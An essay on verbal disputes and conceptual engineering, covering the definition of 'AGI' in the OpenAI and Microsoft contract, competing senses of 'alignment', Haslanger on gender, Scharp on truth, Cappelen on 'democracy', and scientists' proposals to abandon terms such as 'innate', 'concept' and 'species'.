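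If both sides agreed about what individual colonists wanted, the historians were wrong to call the dispute purely factual. Rudolph assumes that they did agree, but historians can easily disagree about people's motives. Hannah-Jones later changed "the colonists" to "some of the colonists", which suggests that the wording was at least part of the problem.

Rudolph also explains why someone might insist that such a dispute is factual. People may say "that's just a fact" to convey that nobody should even consider the other interpretation. Similarly, a parent who says "we don't jump on the bed in our house" to a child who is jumping on the bed is telling the child to stop, even though the sentence is worded as a description.

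We can also ask the parties what would change their minds. If a caller would take Secretariat off the list if they learned he had been drugged, part of the dispute may be factual. If nothing about the horse would make a difference, but separate lists for people and animals would satisfy everyone, the dispute is about who belongs under the heading. Sassarini might still say that the callers disagree about what it is to be an athlete, but even then, learning more about Secretariat wouldn't help them.

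### When a contract depended on "AGI"

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Published definitions make this more exact in different ways. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for ten broad abilities, including reasoning and long-term memory.

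We can call these AGI₁ and AGI₂. A system could be AGI₁ but not AGI₂ if it did most jobs better than people but had to keep written notes because it couldn't form lasting memories. A system that only equalled an educated adult in all ten abilities would be AGI₂ but might not be AGI₁, since surgeons and lawyers would still outperform it at their own work. Two researchers could agree on all of this and have little reason to care which system is called AGI.

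OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a commercial stake in what "AGI" means. Under an agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced that October, once OpenAI declared AGI and a panel of independent experts verified the declaration, OpenAI would stop owing Microsoft a share of new revenue and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to have an independent panel verify it.

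The panel could not have settled the matter by testing alone, because it also needed to know which definition of AGI to apply. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the companies had defined AGI in terms of systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, which is a strange way to define intelligence but can be checked.

On 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Two months later they amended the agreement again. These are the terms that had depended on AGI, alongside those that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April:

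| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | through 2032, exclusive until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | restricted until AGI | allowed for all products |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |

The new announcement doesn't mention AGI and describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. The companies replaced the word with dates and a sum of money without needing to agree on what AGI is, and under those terms neither company has a reason to fight over it any longer.

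### Six problems called "alignment"

No contract fixes what follows from the word "alignment", but people compete for it too. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, written for the AI Objectives Institute, lists six problems that different people call the alignment problem:

- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making the reasoning of AI systems intelligible to people
- making AI systems good at solving problems as people specify them
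- making sure that AI enhances human agency
- teaching advanced AI agents what people value
- making sure that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society

Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. An AI system might do every task it receives very reliably and still help a company harm the public. Someone who calls one of the six "the" alignment problem is therefore assuming something about how it relates to the other five, often without saying so.

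Grietzer thinks this leads to misunderstandings and "fights over linguistic real-estate". Many AI researchers count work on reliability, the third problem, as alignment work. People who worry mainly about takeover dismiss much of it as ordinary product development under a safety label. Grietzer wants both groups to say how they think progress on reliability affects the risk of takeover. That is a substantive question, and separating the six problems makes it easier to ask. But even if the groups agreed on the answer, they might still argue over who may call their work alignment.

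*“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes replacing "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI system to do what its developer or user intends, whether or not that is good, and "goalcraft" would mean working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. The essay compares calling both "alignment" to using one name for designing car engines and programming satellite navigation.

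The essay cites Twitter polls in which people split fairly evenly between the two meanings. It also argues that researchers neglect the choice of goals because the field has no word for it and because work on aimability produces quick, measurable results they can publish. The polls support the claim that the word is ambiguous, but the explanation for the neglect is a guess. Researchers who want quick results would presumably still prefer aimability if both problems had good names.

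Others would rather keep "alignment". One reader of Grietzer's essay preferred to add more specific terms, such as "interpretability" for the second problem, instead of trying to change how everyone talks. Another compared the word to "ethics", which covers everything from organ donation to the nature of moral truth and is still a useful name for a field. This is a good defence of "alignment" as the name of a field, but it doesn't help a reader understand what it means to call a particular AI system "aligned".

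*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* is mainly about such claims. It recounts how researchers first used "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system that people could safely trust to act for them. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 could translate a list of fruit if someone started the list in the right way, but it didn't follow instructions. Researchers found ways to make such models do what people asked, and "alignment" came to refer to this work as well.

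A company may now call a chatbot aligned because it usually behaves as intended. A customer may take this to mean that the chatbot shares human values, or that someone has shown it can be trusted. The essay argues that all the common confusions about "alignment" make AI seem safer than it is. If so, the word reassures customers, and a company has a reason to keep using it even after everyone has distinguished its senses.

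### Who gets the old word?

These cases suggest that after using the subscript gambit to split a word in two, people should also ask which sense keeps the old label and what follows from having it. If nobody minds which sense keeps it, the dispute was merely verbal. Otherwise, the parties should list what comes with the label and argue about that.

"Torture" shows why this can be more difficult than it was for OpenAI and Microsoft. In an example from Plunkett and Sundell, one speaker says waterboarding is torture and another says it isn't. The first follows a United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The second follows a former US Justice Department practice, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. The speakers could agree that waterboarding is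 torture₁ and not torture₂. But laws forbid "torture", so interrogators may be free to use waterboarding if the word is used in the second sense.

The two speakers can't rewrite every law against torture the way two companies can rewrite their own contract, and the word would carry strong condemnation even if no law used it. So they have to argue about what "torture" should cover, and the relevant reasons concern what waterboarding does to people, not dictionary definitions.

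Applying a label more widely can also change what follows from it. Schoolchildren could learn the names of nine planets. If astronomers called more than 100 bodies planets, Pluto would be a planet again, but most children would probably never learn its name.

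## Conceptual engineering: repairing, replacing or abandoning a concept

People who argue about whether waterboarding is torture are trying to decide what an existing word should cover. Conceptual engineers make such decisions deliberately, and also design new concepts. In *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020) list four things people can do about a defective concept: live with it, improve it, replace it for some purposes, or abandon it.

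All four options start from a concept that people already have. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, objects to defining the whole field as repair, since nobody would define bridge engineering as the repair of old bridges. Some of the best work in philosophy has built new concepts. Miranda Fricker, for example, introduced "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as sources of knowledge, as when a jury disbelieves a witness because of her race. Chalmers therefore defines conceptual engineering as designing, evaluating and implementing concepts, where implementing means getting people to use them. The *Introduction to the Special Issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering* (2025) sets this definition beside Herman Cappelen's, which covers assessing and improving the concepts we have.

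Whether a concept is new or revised, its designer also has to choose a word for it. This gives four combinations:

| | Old word | New word |
|---|---|---|
| Revised concept | "marriage", extended to same-sex couples | "access consciousness" |
| New concept | "supervenience" | "epistemic injustice" |

Ned Block thought that "consciousness" covered several different things, so he introduced "access consciousness" for information that a person can use in reasoning and speech, as opposed to what an experience feels like. Philosophers gave the existing word "supervenience" a new meaning. They say that a painting's beauty supervenes on its colours if two paintings with exactly the same colours in the same places can't differ in beauty.

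Chalmers thinks the choice of word makes no difference in theory, because people can state the same claims either way. In practice it makes a large difference. A government that wants to give same-sex couples the standing of married couples can create "civil unions", but the new term lacks the legal roles and associations of "marriage". Reusing an old word keeps its roles and associations, but people may confuse its old and new meanings. A new word is clearer but hard to get people to use.

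Chalmers faced this choice when he and Andy Clark wrote about Otto, a man who keeps his memories in a notebook. They argued that Otto believes what is written there, even before he looks it up. They could have coined "e-believe" for this wider kind of belief and kept the existing meaning of "believe". But they thought the wider concept served the old one's most important purposes, such as explaining what Otto does, and using the old word helped make that point.

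Chalmers usually prefers to keep an old concept alongside a new one, since a concept that is useless for one role may be useful for another. He thinks few concepts are bad enough to abandon entirely.

### Haslanger's definitions of gender and race

Sally Haslanger's work is the best-known attempt to give an old word a revised meaning. *Gender and Race* (Haslanger, 2000) distinguishes three ways to approach a question like "What is gender?". We can examine the concept people already have, investigate what their words refer to, or ask what we need the concept for and define it to serve that purpose. Haslanger takes the last approach, which she later called ameliorative.

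Haslanger wanted concepts of gender and race that would be useful in fighting injustice. They had to help identify and explain lasting inequalities between males and females and between people of different colours. They also had to apply across cultures, which is difficult because there seems to be no social role that females have occupied everywhere. Her solution was to define gender by how a society treats people because of their bodies. A person S is a woman if and only if:

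1. People regularly observe or imagine that S has bodily features which they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
2. According to the dominant ideology of S's society, someone with these features ought to occupy certain social positions, and those positions are in fact subordinate.
3. The first two facts about S contribute to S's systematic subordination in some respect, such as politically, legally or economically.

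The definition of a man replaces "female" with "male" and subordination with privilege. A woman in China in the 1790s and one in the United States in the 1990s had very different lives, but both count as women if their societies held them back because they were female. A rich woman also counts if her firm won't promote her because it expects her to have children.

Haslanger defines race in a similar way. A group is racialized if people take its members' bodily features as evidence of ancestry in a particular region, and this contributes to the group's subordination or privilege. Americans used to racialize the Irish and the Italians but no longer do. She suggests "ethnicity" for groups that people distinguish by ancestry but do not rank.

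If feminists ended the subordination of females, there would still be females but no women by this definition. Haslanger accepts this and thinks feminists should work towards it. The wording sounds odd, but the goal is like that of abolitionists, who wanted a world with no slaves and had nothing against the people who were enslaved.

The obvious objection to Haslanger's definition is that it misclassifies people. By that definition, a queen isn't a woman if everyone recognises her as female but nobody has ever put her at a disadvantage for it. Haslanger doubts that there are many such cases, but says they wouldn't be counterexamples anyway, because she is defining a category for feminist theory and females who aren't oppressed don't belong in it. Jennifer Saul replied that people don't use "woman" this way, and that feminists have political reasons to want a word that covers women who aren't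 subordinated. For example, a campaigner might want to praise a company for treating women as equals, which would be a contradiction under Haslanger's definition.

That campaigner could say "females" instead. The case of a trans woman whom the people around her take to be male is harder. She fails the first condition, so the definition excludes her, as Katharine Jenkins pointed out in 2016. Haslanger can't reply that only the word's ordinary meaning is at stake. Her own standard is whether leaving someone out conflicts with the feminist values behind the inquiry, and many feminists think that excluding trans women does. Setting a purpose first therefore changes what counts as a counterexample. The queen no longer counts, because she shows only that the definition departs from ordinary usage, but the trans woman does, because excluding her counts against the claim that the definition serves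 its purpose.

### Scharp's two concepts of truth

Kevin Scharp thinks that truth has a different kind of defect. In *Replacing Truth* (2013) he argued that the concept is inconsistent, because its own rules lead to a contradiction. Two of these rules seem too obvious to mention:

- Out: from "p is true", infer p.
- In: from p, infer "p is true".

If it is true that snow is white, then snow is white, and the reverse. Now let L be the sentence "L is not true". This is a version of the ancient liar paradox, and the contradiction takes four steps:

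1. Suppose that L is true.
2. By the Out rule, we can infer L itself, which is the sentence "L is not true".
3. This contradicts the supposition, so L is not true.
4. We have now proved the sentence "L is not true", which is L. By the In rule, L is true.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. Some philosophers respond by changing the rules of logic that the argument relies on. Scharp instead splits the concept of truth into descending truth, which keeps only the Out rule, and ascending truth, which keeps only the In rule.

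Let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". If D were descending true, we could infer by the Out rule that D is not descending true, a contradiction. So D is not descending true. As before, this conclusion is the sentence itself, but descending truth has no In rule, so we can't go on to infer the contradictory claim that D is descending true.

Let A be the sentence "A is not ascending true". Suppose A is not ascending true. That is the sentence A, so by the In rule A is ascending true, which contradicts the supposition. So A is ascending true. Without an Out rule, we can't infer that A is not ascending true, so this argument doesn't produce a paradox either.

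Neither concept does everything that truth did. We proved D, so we should accept it, but we also have to deny that it is descending true. A is ascending true even though what it states is wrong, so learning that a sentence is ascending true isn't always a good reason to believe it.

Ordinary reasoning uses both rules. Suppose one juror checks each of a witness's statements against camera footage and reports that everything she said was true. Another juror, who knows only that the witness said the car was red, concludes from this report that it was red. The first juror relied on the In rule and the second on the Out rule. With Scharp's concepts, the first could report only that the statements were ascending true, but the second would need to know that they were descending true to reach that conclusion.

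This doesn't matter for a statement about a car, because Scharp's two concepts apply to exactly the same sentences except where there is a risk of paradox. The jurors can keep saying "true", and Scharp wants the replacements mainly for theories of language and logic. But people can't always spot a paradox by looking at a single sentence. If Ann's only remark today is "What Bob says is true", and Bob's is "What Ann says is not true", neither remark is odd in itself, but together they produce the same contradiction as L.

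Scharp's split resembles Chalmers' subscript gambit but has a different aim. Anna and Ben numbered two kinds of freedom to find out what they disagreed about. Scharp splits truth to remove a paradox, which can arise even for someone thinking alone. Barring the word "true" would also remove the paradox, but then the jurors couldn't sum up a long testimony without repeating it.

### Cappelen's case against "democracy"

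People can also stop using a word without adopting a successor. At one of Oscar Wilde's trials in 1895, the opposing lawyer kept asking whether he thought a certain story was blasphemous. Wilde called it disgusting and horrible, but would not answer the question as put. "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine," he said. Cappelen (2023), in *The Concept of Democracy*, uses the exchange to introduce what he calls abandonment, and sets out four kinds of reason for it:

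- Mismatch: the word doesn't pick out what people want to talk about. The astronomer Le Verrier gave the name "Vulcan" to a planet that he thought was affecting Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet.
- Verbal disputes: people define the word in different ways and keep forgetting that they do.
- Bad effects: using the word does harm, as slurs do.
- Better alternatives: people can say what they wanted to say in other words.

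None of these four is conclusive, but Cappelen thinks that together they make the case about as strong as it can be, and that all four apply to "democracy" and "democratic".

Cappelen's boldest claim is that the two words probably have no meaning. They work well enough for a few friends choosing where to eat, but even in small groups it is hard to say what makes a decision democratic. His philosophy department usually settles the time of a job interview by talking until everyone agrees, without a vote. And if a dictator let the department vote between 9 a.m. on Wednesday and 2 a.m. on Thursday, that wouldn't make the decision democratic. Officials in a country of 100 million people make an enormous number of decisions, and Cappelen thinks no fact determines how many of these, or which kinds, must be democratic for the country to be a democracy.

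Cappelen compares "democracy" with "turkey", which originally meant the guinea fowl, a bird that reached western Europe through Turkey. People then began to use "turkey" for an American bird as well, and the philosopher Gareth Evans held that for a while it referred to neither. The word eventually came to mean the American bird, but Cappelen thinks "democracy" lost its simple early meaning and never acquired another. Experts might have fixed its meaning, as doctors have fixed the meaning of "arthritis", but political theorists disagree, and many people would sooner defer to a president than to a theorist.

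This argument seems to prove too much, because nobody can say how many hairs a man may have and still be bald, yet "bald" has a meaning. Cappelen would answer that "democracy" isn't just vague, because people use it in conflicting ways. But he treats Norway as a standard example of what people call a democracy and North Korea as a standard contrast, and such wide agreement is some reason to think the word means something. He describes his arguments as considerations rather than proof.

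The complaint about verbal disputes doesn't depend on this claim. In a Dutch survey from the 1970s, 39% of the 890 people who gave a valid answer associated democracy with liberty, and about 10% with some kind of equality. Cappelen also compares the journalist Jennifer Rubin's statement that many Republicans reject democratic values with Donald Trump's statement that he was the one trying to save American democracy. Cappelen doubts that they have the same thing in mind, or even anything definite, and concludes that they are talking past each other. They probably are when they use the word, but if they gave it up, they would still disagree about whether Trump lost the 2020 election, which is the more important dispute.

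### How to talk without the word

Cappelen recommends using Chalmers' method of elimination as a permanent habit, not just as a test. To discuss how a group makes decisions, we can ask who belongs to it, what it has to decide, how it decides, and how members and others can influence the result. At Harvard, for instance, the president makes the final decision on whether a professor gets tenure, after hearing from departments and outside experts. Once we have described this arrangement and asked whether it produces good decisions or treats people fairly, asking whether it is democratic wouldn't add anything.

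Cappelen applies this to the news. In 2021 Republicans in Texas proposed to restrict postal voting and ban 24-hour polling places, and both parties accused each other of threatening democracy. He would rather ask how the restrictions would affect people's ability to vote, and whether those effects are acceptable. A 2020 article in *The Atlantic* had a headline about Hungary killing democracy, but its complaints were that Viktor Orbán's government had restricted the press, weakened the courts and taken on emergency powers. Without the word "undemocratic", a writer has to explain why each of these things is bad.

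Brennan (2026), reviewing Cappelen's book in *Herman Cappelen, The Concept of Democracy*, recalls an academic book with the same fault. Its author asked what it takes to do something democratically and built controversial political commitments into the answer, so that anyone who cared about democracy appeared to share them and the author didn't have to defend them. Cappelen makes a related complaint about Brennan's own book, *Against Democracy*. He says the title is like announcing that you are against puppies, and that Brennan's proposal to give knowledgeable citizens more political power doesn't need the word "democracy".

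A common objection is that the same arguments would also force people to give up "justice", "freedom" and many other words. Cappelen answers that we should give those words up too if they are equally defective and we have better ones, but that each case needs its own investigation. This is a fair reply, but much depends on whether the alternatives are better. His substitutes use words like "fair" and "free", and a dispute about whether an election was fair may be no easier to settle than one about whether it was democratic.

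Others follow W. B. Gallie, who in 1956 called democracy an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use people will always dispute. On this view, the disagreement is normal and no reason to drop the word. Cappelen replies that nobody has developed the idea of essential contestedness well enough to explain how a word can have a meaning despite so much disagreement. *Keep using “democracy” in political theory* (2025) defends political theorists' use of the word against him. Cappelen's complaint is that these theorists define the word differently and then argue as if they hadn't. They may look like the easiest group to defend because they often define the word before using it, but the defence depends on how often they lose track of one another's definitions.

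The word "democracy" is also hard to abandon where rules contain it. The treaties of the European Union name democracy among the values that members must respect, and a government that seriously breaches those values can lose its voting rights. A lawyer using this rule against a government can list restrictions on the press and the courts, but must then argue that they breach the values the treaty names. Cappelen's vocabulary would make the list clearer, but it can't replace the argument, which may be a metalinguistic negotiation over what "democracy" should cover.

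### Can anyone change what a word means?

Cappelen argued in 2018 that nobody controls whether a repair to a word's meaning succeeds. He relies on externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind, such as how people first introduced the word, how they passed it on, and how experts use it. A patient who decides that "arthritis" will cover the pain in his thigh hasn't changed the word's meaning, because doctors use it only for joints. No one can alter a word's history, and hardly anyone can direct how millions of other people use it. If meaning depends on these things, a philosopher can't change what "woman" means just by publishing a better definition.

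The meaning of "turkey" changed without anyone having to plan it. Words change their meanings all the time, but that doesn't show that anyone can steer the change.

Abandonment avoids part of this problem. Anyone who thinks a word is useless can stop using it today, and Cappelen says he did this with "intuition". Persuading other people to stop is no easier than changing any other social habit. Cappelen mentions argument, disapproval and, in some cases, the law as ways to get them to stop. Academics can lose their jobs for using racial slurs, and France's Toubon Law restricts English expressions in public documents.

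Other philosophers think Cappelen exaggerates the difficulty of repair. Chalmers argues that changing how people use a word is enough for most purposes, and Steffen Koch, Mark Pinder and Jared Riggs make related points. Suppose everyone applies "marriage" to same-sex couples, but because of the word's history it still refers only to unions of a man and a woman. Married same-sex couples would have the same rights and social standing as other married couples, so it is hard to see why what the word refers to should matter.

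A writer can also announce what she will mean by a word. If she begins an article by saying that she will use "fish" to mean cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, her readers will understand her, whatever "fish" means in English. Pinder's reply to externalism relies on this difference between what a word means in a language and what a speaker means by it on an occasion. The reply covers much academic work, where a definition has to last only as long as the argument. But it helps Haslanger less if she wants to change how a society thinks about women, because most people will never read her definition.

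This leaves the problem of persuading people, which Chalmers thinks is much harder than any problem about meaning. He estimates that perhaps fifty people work on conceptual engineering, so a speaker at a conference that many of them attend has a chance, though not a big one, of changing how they use that phrase. He has occasionally got other philosophers to adopt his terms, mostly technical ones in small groups, but says such attempts fail much more often than they succeed.

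A small group can drop a word more easily if its members can make a binding agreement. OpenAI and Microsoft stopped relying on "AGI" in April 2026 by amending a contract between them. Taking "democracy" out of the European treaties, by contrast, would require all 27 member states to ratify the change.

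## What happened when scientists proposed to drop a term

Most sciences have no procedure for retiring a word, though astronomers did vote on "planet". But researchers and philosophers regularly propose that a science drop one of its central terms, and how scientists respond is some evidence of how well a ban works outside a single conversation.

In 2017 the philosophers Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers described how such proposals usually arise. Scientists adopt a word when they know only a small part of what they will later study. They stretch it to cover new cases, and every definition turns out to have exceptions. Eventually they notice that several definitions are useful for different purposes. A biologist trying to create life in a laboratory can define it by the capacity to evolve, because she can watch whether her products evolve. That definition is little help to someone searching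 for life on another planet, since no search lasts long enough to observe evolution.

Once a term has split like this, eliminativists keep only the more specific words, while pluralists keep the general one too. Taylor and Vickers would drop a word only in some debates, mainly those in which it has many uses and the argument depends heavily on it. They doubt that defining the word is enough. For example, Mathias Frisch argued in 2005 that classical electrodynamics, the physics of charged particles and fields, is an inconsistent theory. He explained what he meant by "theory", but critics who used the word slightly differently still said he was wrong.

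Taylor and Vickers also think people lose little by dropping a word, because they can say what matters in other words. That seems right for "theory" but would be false for a bedrock concept.

### Twenty-six definitions of "innate"

People call a trait innate when they think it belongs to an animal's inborn nature. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked Konrad Lorenz's division of behaviour into innate and acquired. He argued that every trait develops through a process that experience can affect in ways that are easy to miss. Niko Tinbergen, who had taken up Lorenz's research programme, conceded that the distinction was a poor tool for studying behaviour and eventually gave up the term. Lorenz kept the term and went on revising his definition.

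In *What is Innateness?*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths (2001) revived the case for dropping the word "innate", calling the concept "irretrievably confused". He thinks the concept comes from a widespread belief that each species has an inner essence which makes its members what they are. Because this belief is so natural to people, he expected better definitions of "innate" to fail, and recommended new, neutral terms for the various things scientists need to describe.

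To see whether any definition could work, Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined 26 candidates. They rejected 18 of them:

- Three apply to no trait at all. For instance, no trait is "genetically determined" if that means that it needs nothing but genes to develop.
- Two apply to every trait, since genes influence all of them, and every trait is unaffected by some changes in the environment.
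- Seven rely on notions that are themselves unclear or disputed, such as "genetic information" and "normal development".
- The other six have various faults. "Present at birth", for example, leaves out sexual behaviour that appears only in adults and lets in things that animals learn before birth.

The remaining eight are scientifically useful, but they disagree about which traits are innate. This is how Mameli and Bateson judged five traits by four of the eight:

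| Trait | Appears reliably at a particular stage of life | Typical of the species | Spread through natural selection on genetic differences | Protected by an evolved mechanism against later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming in rats | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Catching fish, in ospreys | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Being female, in turtles | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Phenylketonuria, a human genetic disease | yes | no | no | no |
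| The human belief that water is a liquid | to some extent | yes | possibly | yes |

The osprey shows how natural selection can favour something that animals have to learn. Young ospreys take a long time to learn to snatch fish from the water. Suppose that ospreys once didn't fish, and a mutation then made some of them able or inclined to learn to fish. If those birds left more offspring, the mutation would spread, and so would fishing. The skill would be a product of natural selection even though every osprey would still have to learn it.

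Researchers therefore make a mistake if they show that a trait is innate in one sense and conclude that it is innate in another. The biologist Patrick Bateson had complained of this for years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, psychologists sometimes infer that the environment has no influence on a trait just because it is present at birth. Mallard ducklings are a counterexample. They recognise the calls of adult mallards soon after hatching, but they do it better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg.

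Mameli and Bateson similarly criticize evolutionary psychologists for inferring that all normal people today develop the mental traits that would have helped people survive in the Pleistocene. This may be true of some traits, but it needs evidence of its own because the surroundings in which children grow up have changed a great deal since then.

If most traits turned out to have either nearly all of the eight properties or hardly any, they would keep "innate" as a label for the first group. If traits were spread evenly between the two extremes, they would drop the distinction. Until someone finds out, they recommend naming each property separately. As with Carnap's tests for electric current, using a single word amounts to predicting that the properties occur together. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers still disagree about whether they do. Nicholas Shea thinks they don't, while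 Muhammad Ali Khalidi thinks they do in psychology.

### Did scientists stop saying "innate"?

Others defended the word by giving it a better definition. Khalidi (2009), in *Should we eliminate the innate?*, replied to Griffiths and Edouard Machery by limiting the term to mental abilities. On his account, an ability is innate if it tends to develop from experience that contains much less information than the ability itself. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, defined innateness for all biological traits. On their account, a trait is innate to the degree that it is caused by factors inside the organism when it first comes into existence. Either definition would remove the ambiguity if everyone adopted it. But according to the encyclopedia, the philosophers who propose new definitions rarely cite each other, so they may just be adding to Mameli and Bateson's list.

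Fiona Cowie would keep the word "innate". She points out that Noam Chomsky and his followers used the concept in much productive research on how children acquire language, and that vague concepts can lead to discoveries. But nobody knows how much faster the research would have gone without the concept. Psychologists also published many papers about instincts in the early twentieth century, and hardly anyone cites them now.

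The evidence on what scientists did is thin. Northcott and Piccinini searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for "innateness" in May 2017 and got 97,954 results. Of these, 40,205 were from the previous five years and 27,981 from the five years before that. The increase is only weak evidence that the word wasn't in decline, because scientists were also publishing more papers on everything, and many of the results were probably about "innate immunity", which has little to do with the dispute. No study seems to compare how scientists used "innate" before and after Griffiths's proposal.

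A few experiments suggest that the old habits persisted. Griffiths and his colleagues described birdsong to people without scientific training, varying whether the song was insensitive to the environment, typical of the species or useful to the bird. Each of these features made people more willing to call the song innate. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels later gave the questionnaire to scientists and found the same pattern, though their sample was fairly small. However, biologists rated the concept as less important to their own field than psychologists and linguists did to theirs. This might be a lasting effect of Lehrman's criticism, but it might also reflect what biologists study.

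People responded to "in the DNA" much as they did to "innate", so if a journal barred only "innate", researchers might switch to "in the DNA". Yudkowsky's taboo covers synonyms for this reason. People answered more systematically when Knobe and Samuels showed them how the cases differed and asked them to explain their answers. So people who keep the word but have to give reasons for using it may get some of the benefit of a ban.

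### Does psychology need the word "concept"?

Machery made a still bolder proposal in his 2009 book *Doing without Concepts*, which argues that psychologists should give up the word "concept". By a concept of dogs, psychologists roughly mean the knowledge about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in thinking about them. Machery held that this knowledge comes in at least three forms:

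- A prototype describes what dogs are typically like.
- Exemplars are memories of particular dogs.
- A theory explains things about dogs, such as why a puppy grows up to look like its parents.

According to *Review of Machery, ‘Doing Without Concepts’*, Machery argued that these forms have very little in common even when they are all about the same animal. If he is right, a psychologist who discovered how people store prototypes would have learned little about how they store theories, and there would be few general truths about "concepts" to discover.

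Psychologists already had experimental evidence for each form. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort dot patterns that were distorted versions of a few originals. They later sorted the originals, which they had never seen, about as well as the patterns they had practised on. They seemed to have formed a summary of each group.

In 1991 Scott Allen and Lee Brooks gave people a rule for sorting imaginary animals into two kinds. Although the rule always gave the right answer, people made more mistakes with a new animal if it closely resembled one they remembered from the other kind. This suggests that they were also using memories of individual animals.

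Lance Rips (1989) asked people about a round object between a quarter and a pizza in size. They tended to say that it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. They knew that pizzas come in many sizes while quarters are all made the same size, and they relied on this knowledge more than on resemblance to classify the object.

The evidence that people use theories as well as resemblance is fairly persuasive, but prototypes are harder to separate from exemplars. Someone who remembered only the dot patterns they had practised on could also do well with the originals, because each original resembles all the patterns made from it. Virtel writes in *A Response to Machery's Response* that he and Gualtiero Piccinini challenged Machery for having too little evidence that people use prototypes and exemplars in distinct mental processes. He says Machery answered by weakening his argument.

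Other critics accepted that there are several kinds of concept but wanted to keep the word. Weiskopf (2020), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, argues that the evidence supports pluralism. He also thinks that concepts are the parts that make up thoughts, and that Machery assumes this in much of his own theory. If he is right, prototypes, exemplars and theories have at least one important thing in common. James Hampton thought psychologists need the general concept to explore how the kinds are connected.

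The review *Doing without concepts by Edouard Machery* (2010) objects that Machery multiplies concepts instead of eliminating them. Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, similarly says that Machery and Griffiths only dissolve a category. When astronomers gave up Vulcan, they stopped believing in a planet, but Machery still believes in prototypes, exemplars and theories. His disagreement with Weiskopf is partly about whether to keep the word "concept" for all three. It would be clearer to ask what psychologists can discover that is true of all of them.

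Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, says that the proposal to eliminate the term "concept" has met with a lot of opposition. That is evidence of how philosophers and psychologists received the argument, but none of these replies measured whether psychologists began to use "concept" less often or to say "prototype" instead.

### More than thirty kinds of species

The term "species" in biology is even more fragmented. Conix and Chi (2020) note in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism* that it has split into more than thirty concepts. One groups organisms that can breed together and have fertile offspring, and another groups them by common descent. The first doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually, but biologists have reason to keep it because interbreeding has shaped the evolution of many other organisms.

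Marc Ereshefsky proposed in 1992 that biologists stop using the general term "species", partly because he thought it didn't help them communicate. By 2010 he had changed his mind. He noted that students learn the word from the start and that field guides and laws use it, and he saw no pressing need to drop it if biologists were careful. These reasons show that the word would be difficult to remove, but not that it is useful. His reversal is the clearest outcome of any of these proposals, though it is only one philosopher's change of mind.

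Mameli and Bateson give a better reason to keep "species". For multicellular organisms that reproduce sexually, the rival definitions often agree about whether a group is a species, because living things come in clumps. The word is therefore a fair summary of several properties that tend to go together, and nobody has shown the same for "innate".

The senses of "gene" don't agree nearly so well, but geneticists have still found the word useful. Classical geneticists identified a gene by the difference it made to an organism, such as the colour of a fly's eyes, without knowing what it was made of. Molecular biologists can identify one by its chemical sequence. Conix and Chi recount Kenneth Waters's argument that classical geneticists didn't need a complete theory of development. They found mutations that interfered with a process and used them to investigate how it worked.

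Cowie thinks that geneticists learned a great deal from having several incompatible ideas of the gene. If they had kept only one, they might never have worked out how something that parents pass on to their offspring is related to something that helps make a protein. We can't rerun history to check this, but it is plausible that geneticists used "gene" to mark a shared problem before anyone could say exactly what a gene was, and they could still specify a sequence whenever an experiment required it.

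### A word that brings researchers together

Conix and Chi defend the philosophical term "natural kind" in much the same way. A natural kind is supposed to be a category that reflects a real division in nature, as gold does, and not just a convenient grouping. Ian Hacking thought the phrase had become useless because philosophers applied it to such different things. He predicted that deleting every mention of natural kinds from any helpful discussion of science would make the discussion simpler and clearer.

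Conix and Chi accept that "natural kind" is too vague to explain much, but argue that it helps researchers find each other's work. They collected 96 articles about natural kinds, published in leading philosophy journals between 2001 and 2017, and linked authors who had cited the same works. The links formed one closely connected network. When they did the same with 62 articles about objectivity, another vague concept, they found many scattered groups.

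They then mapped 539 articles on natural kinds from all fields. Psychologists who study emotion had few links to psychologists who study how people categorise things, but both groups were linked to the philosophers. A similar map of 525 articles on laws of nature showed a fairly connected group of philosophers without stable links to other fields.

This is unusually concrete evidence about a word's usefulness, but it doesn't show that the phrase created the network. Researchers interested in classification might have read each other's work even if they had used a different term, and Conix and Chi acknowledge that they can't compare the debate with one in which nobody had ever used "natural kind". Their result also doesn't test Hacking's prediction, because a phrase can bring people together without making their arguments clearer.

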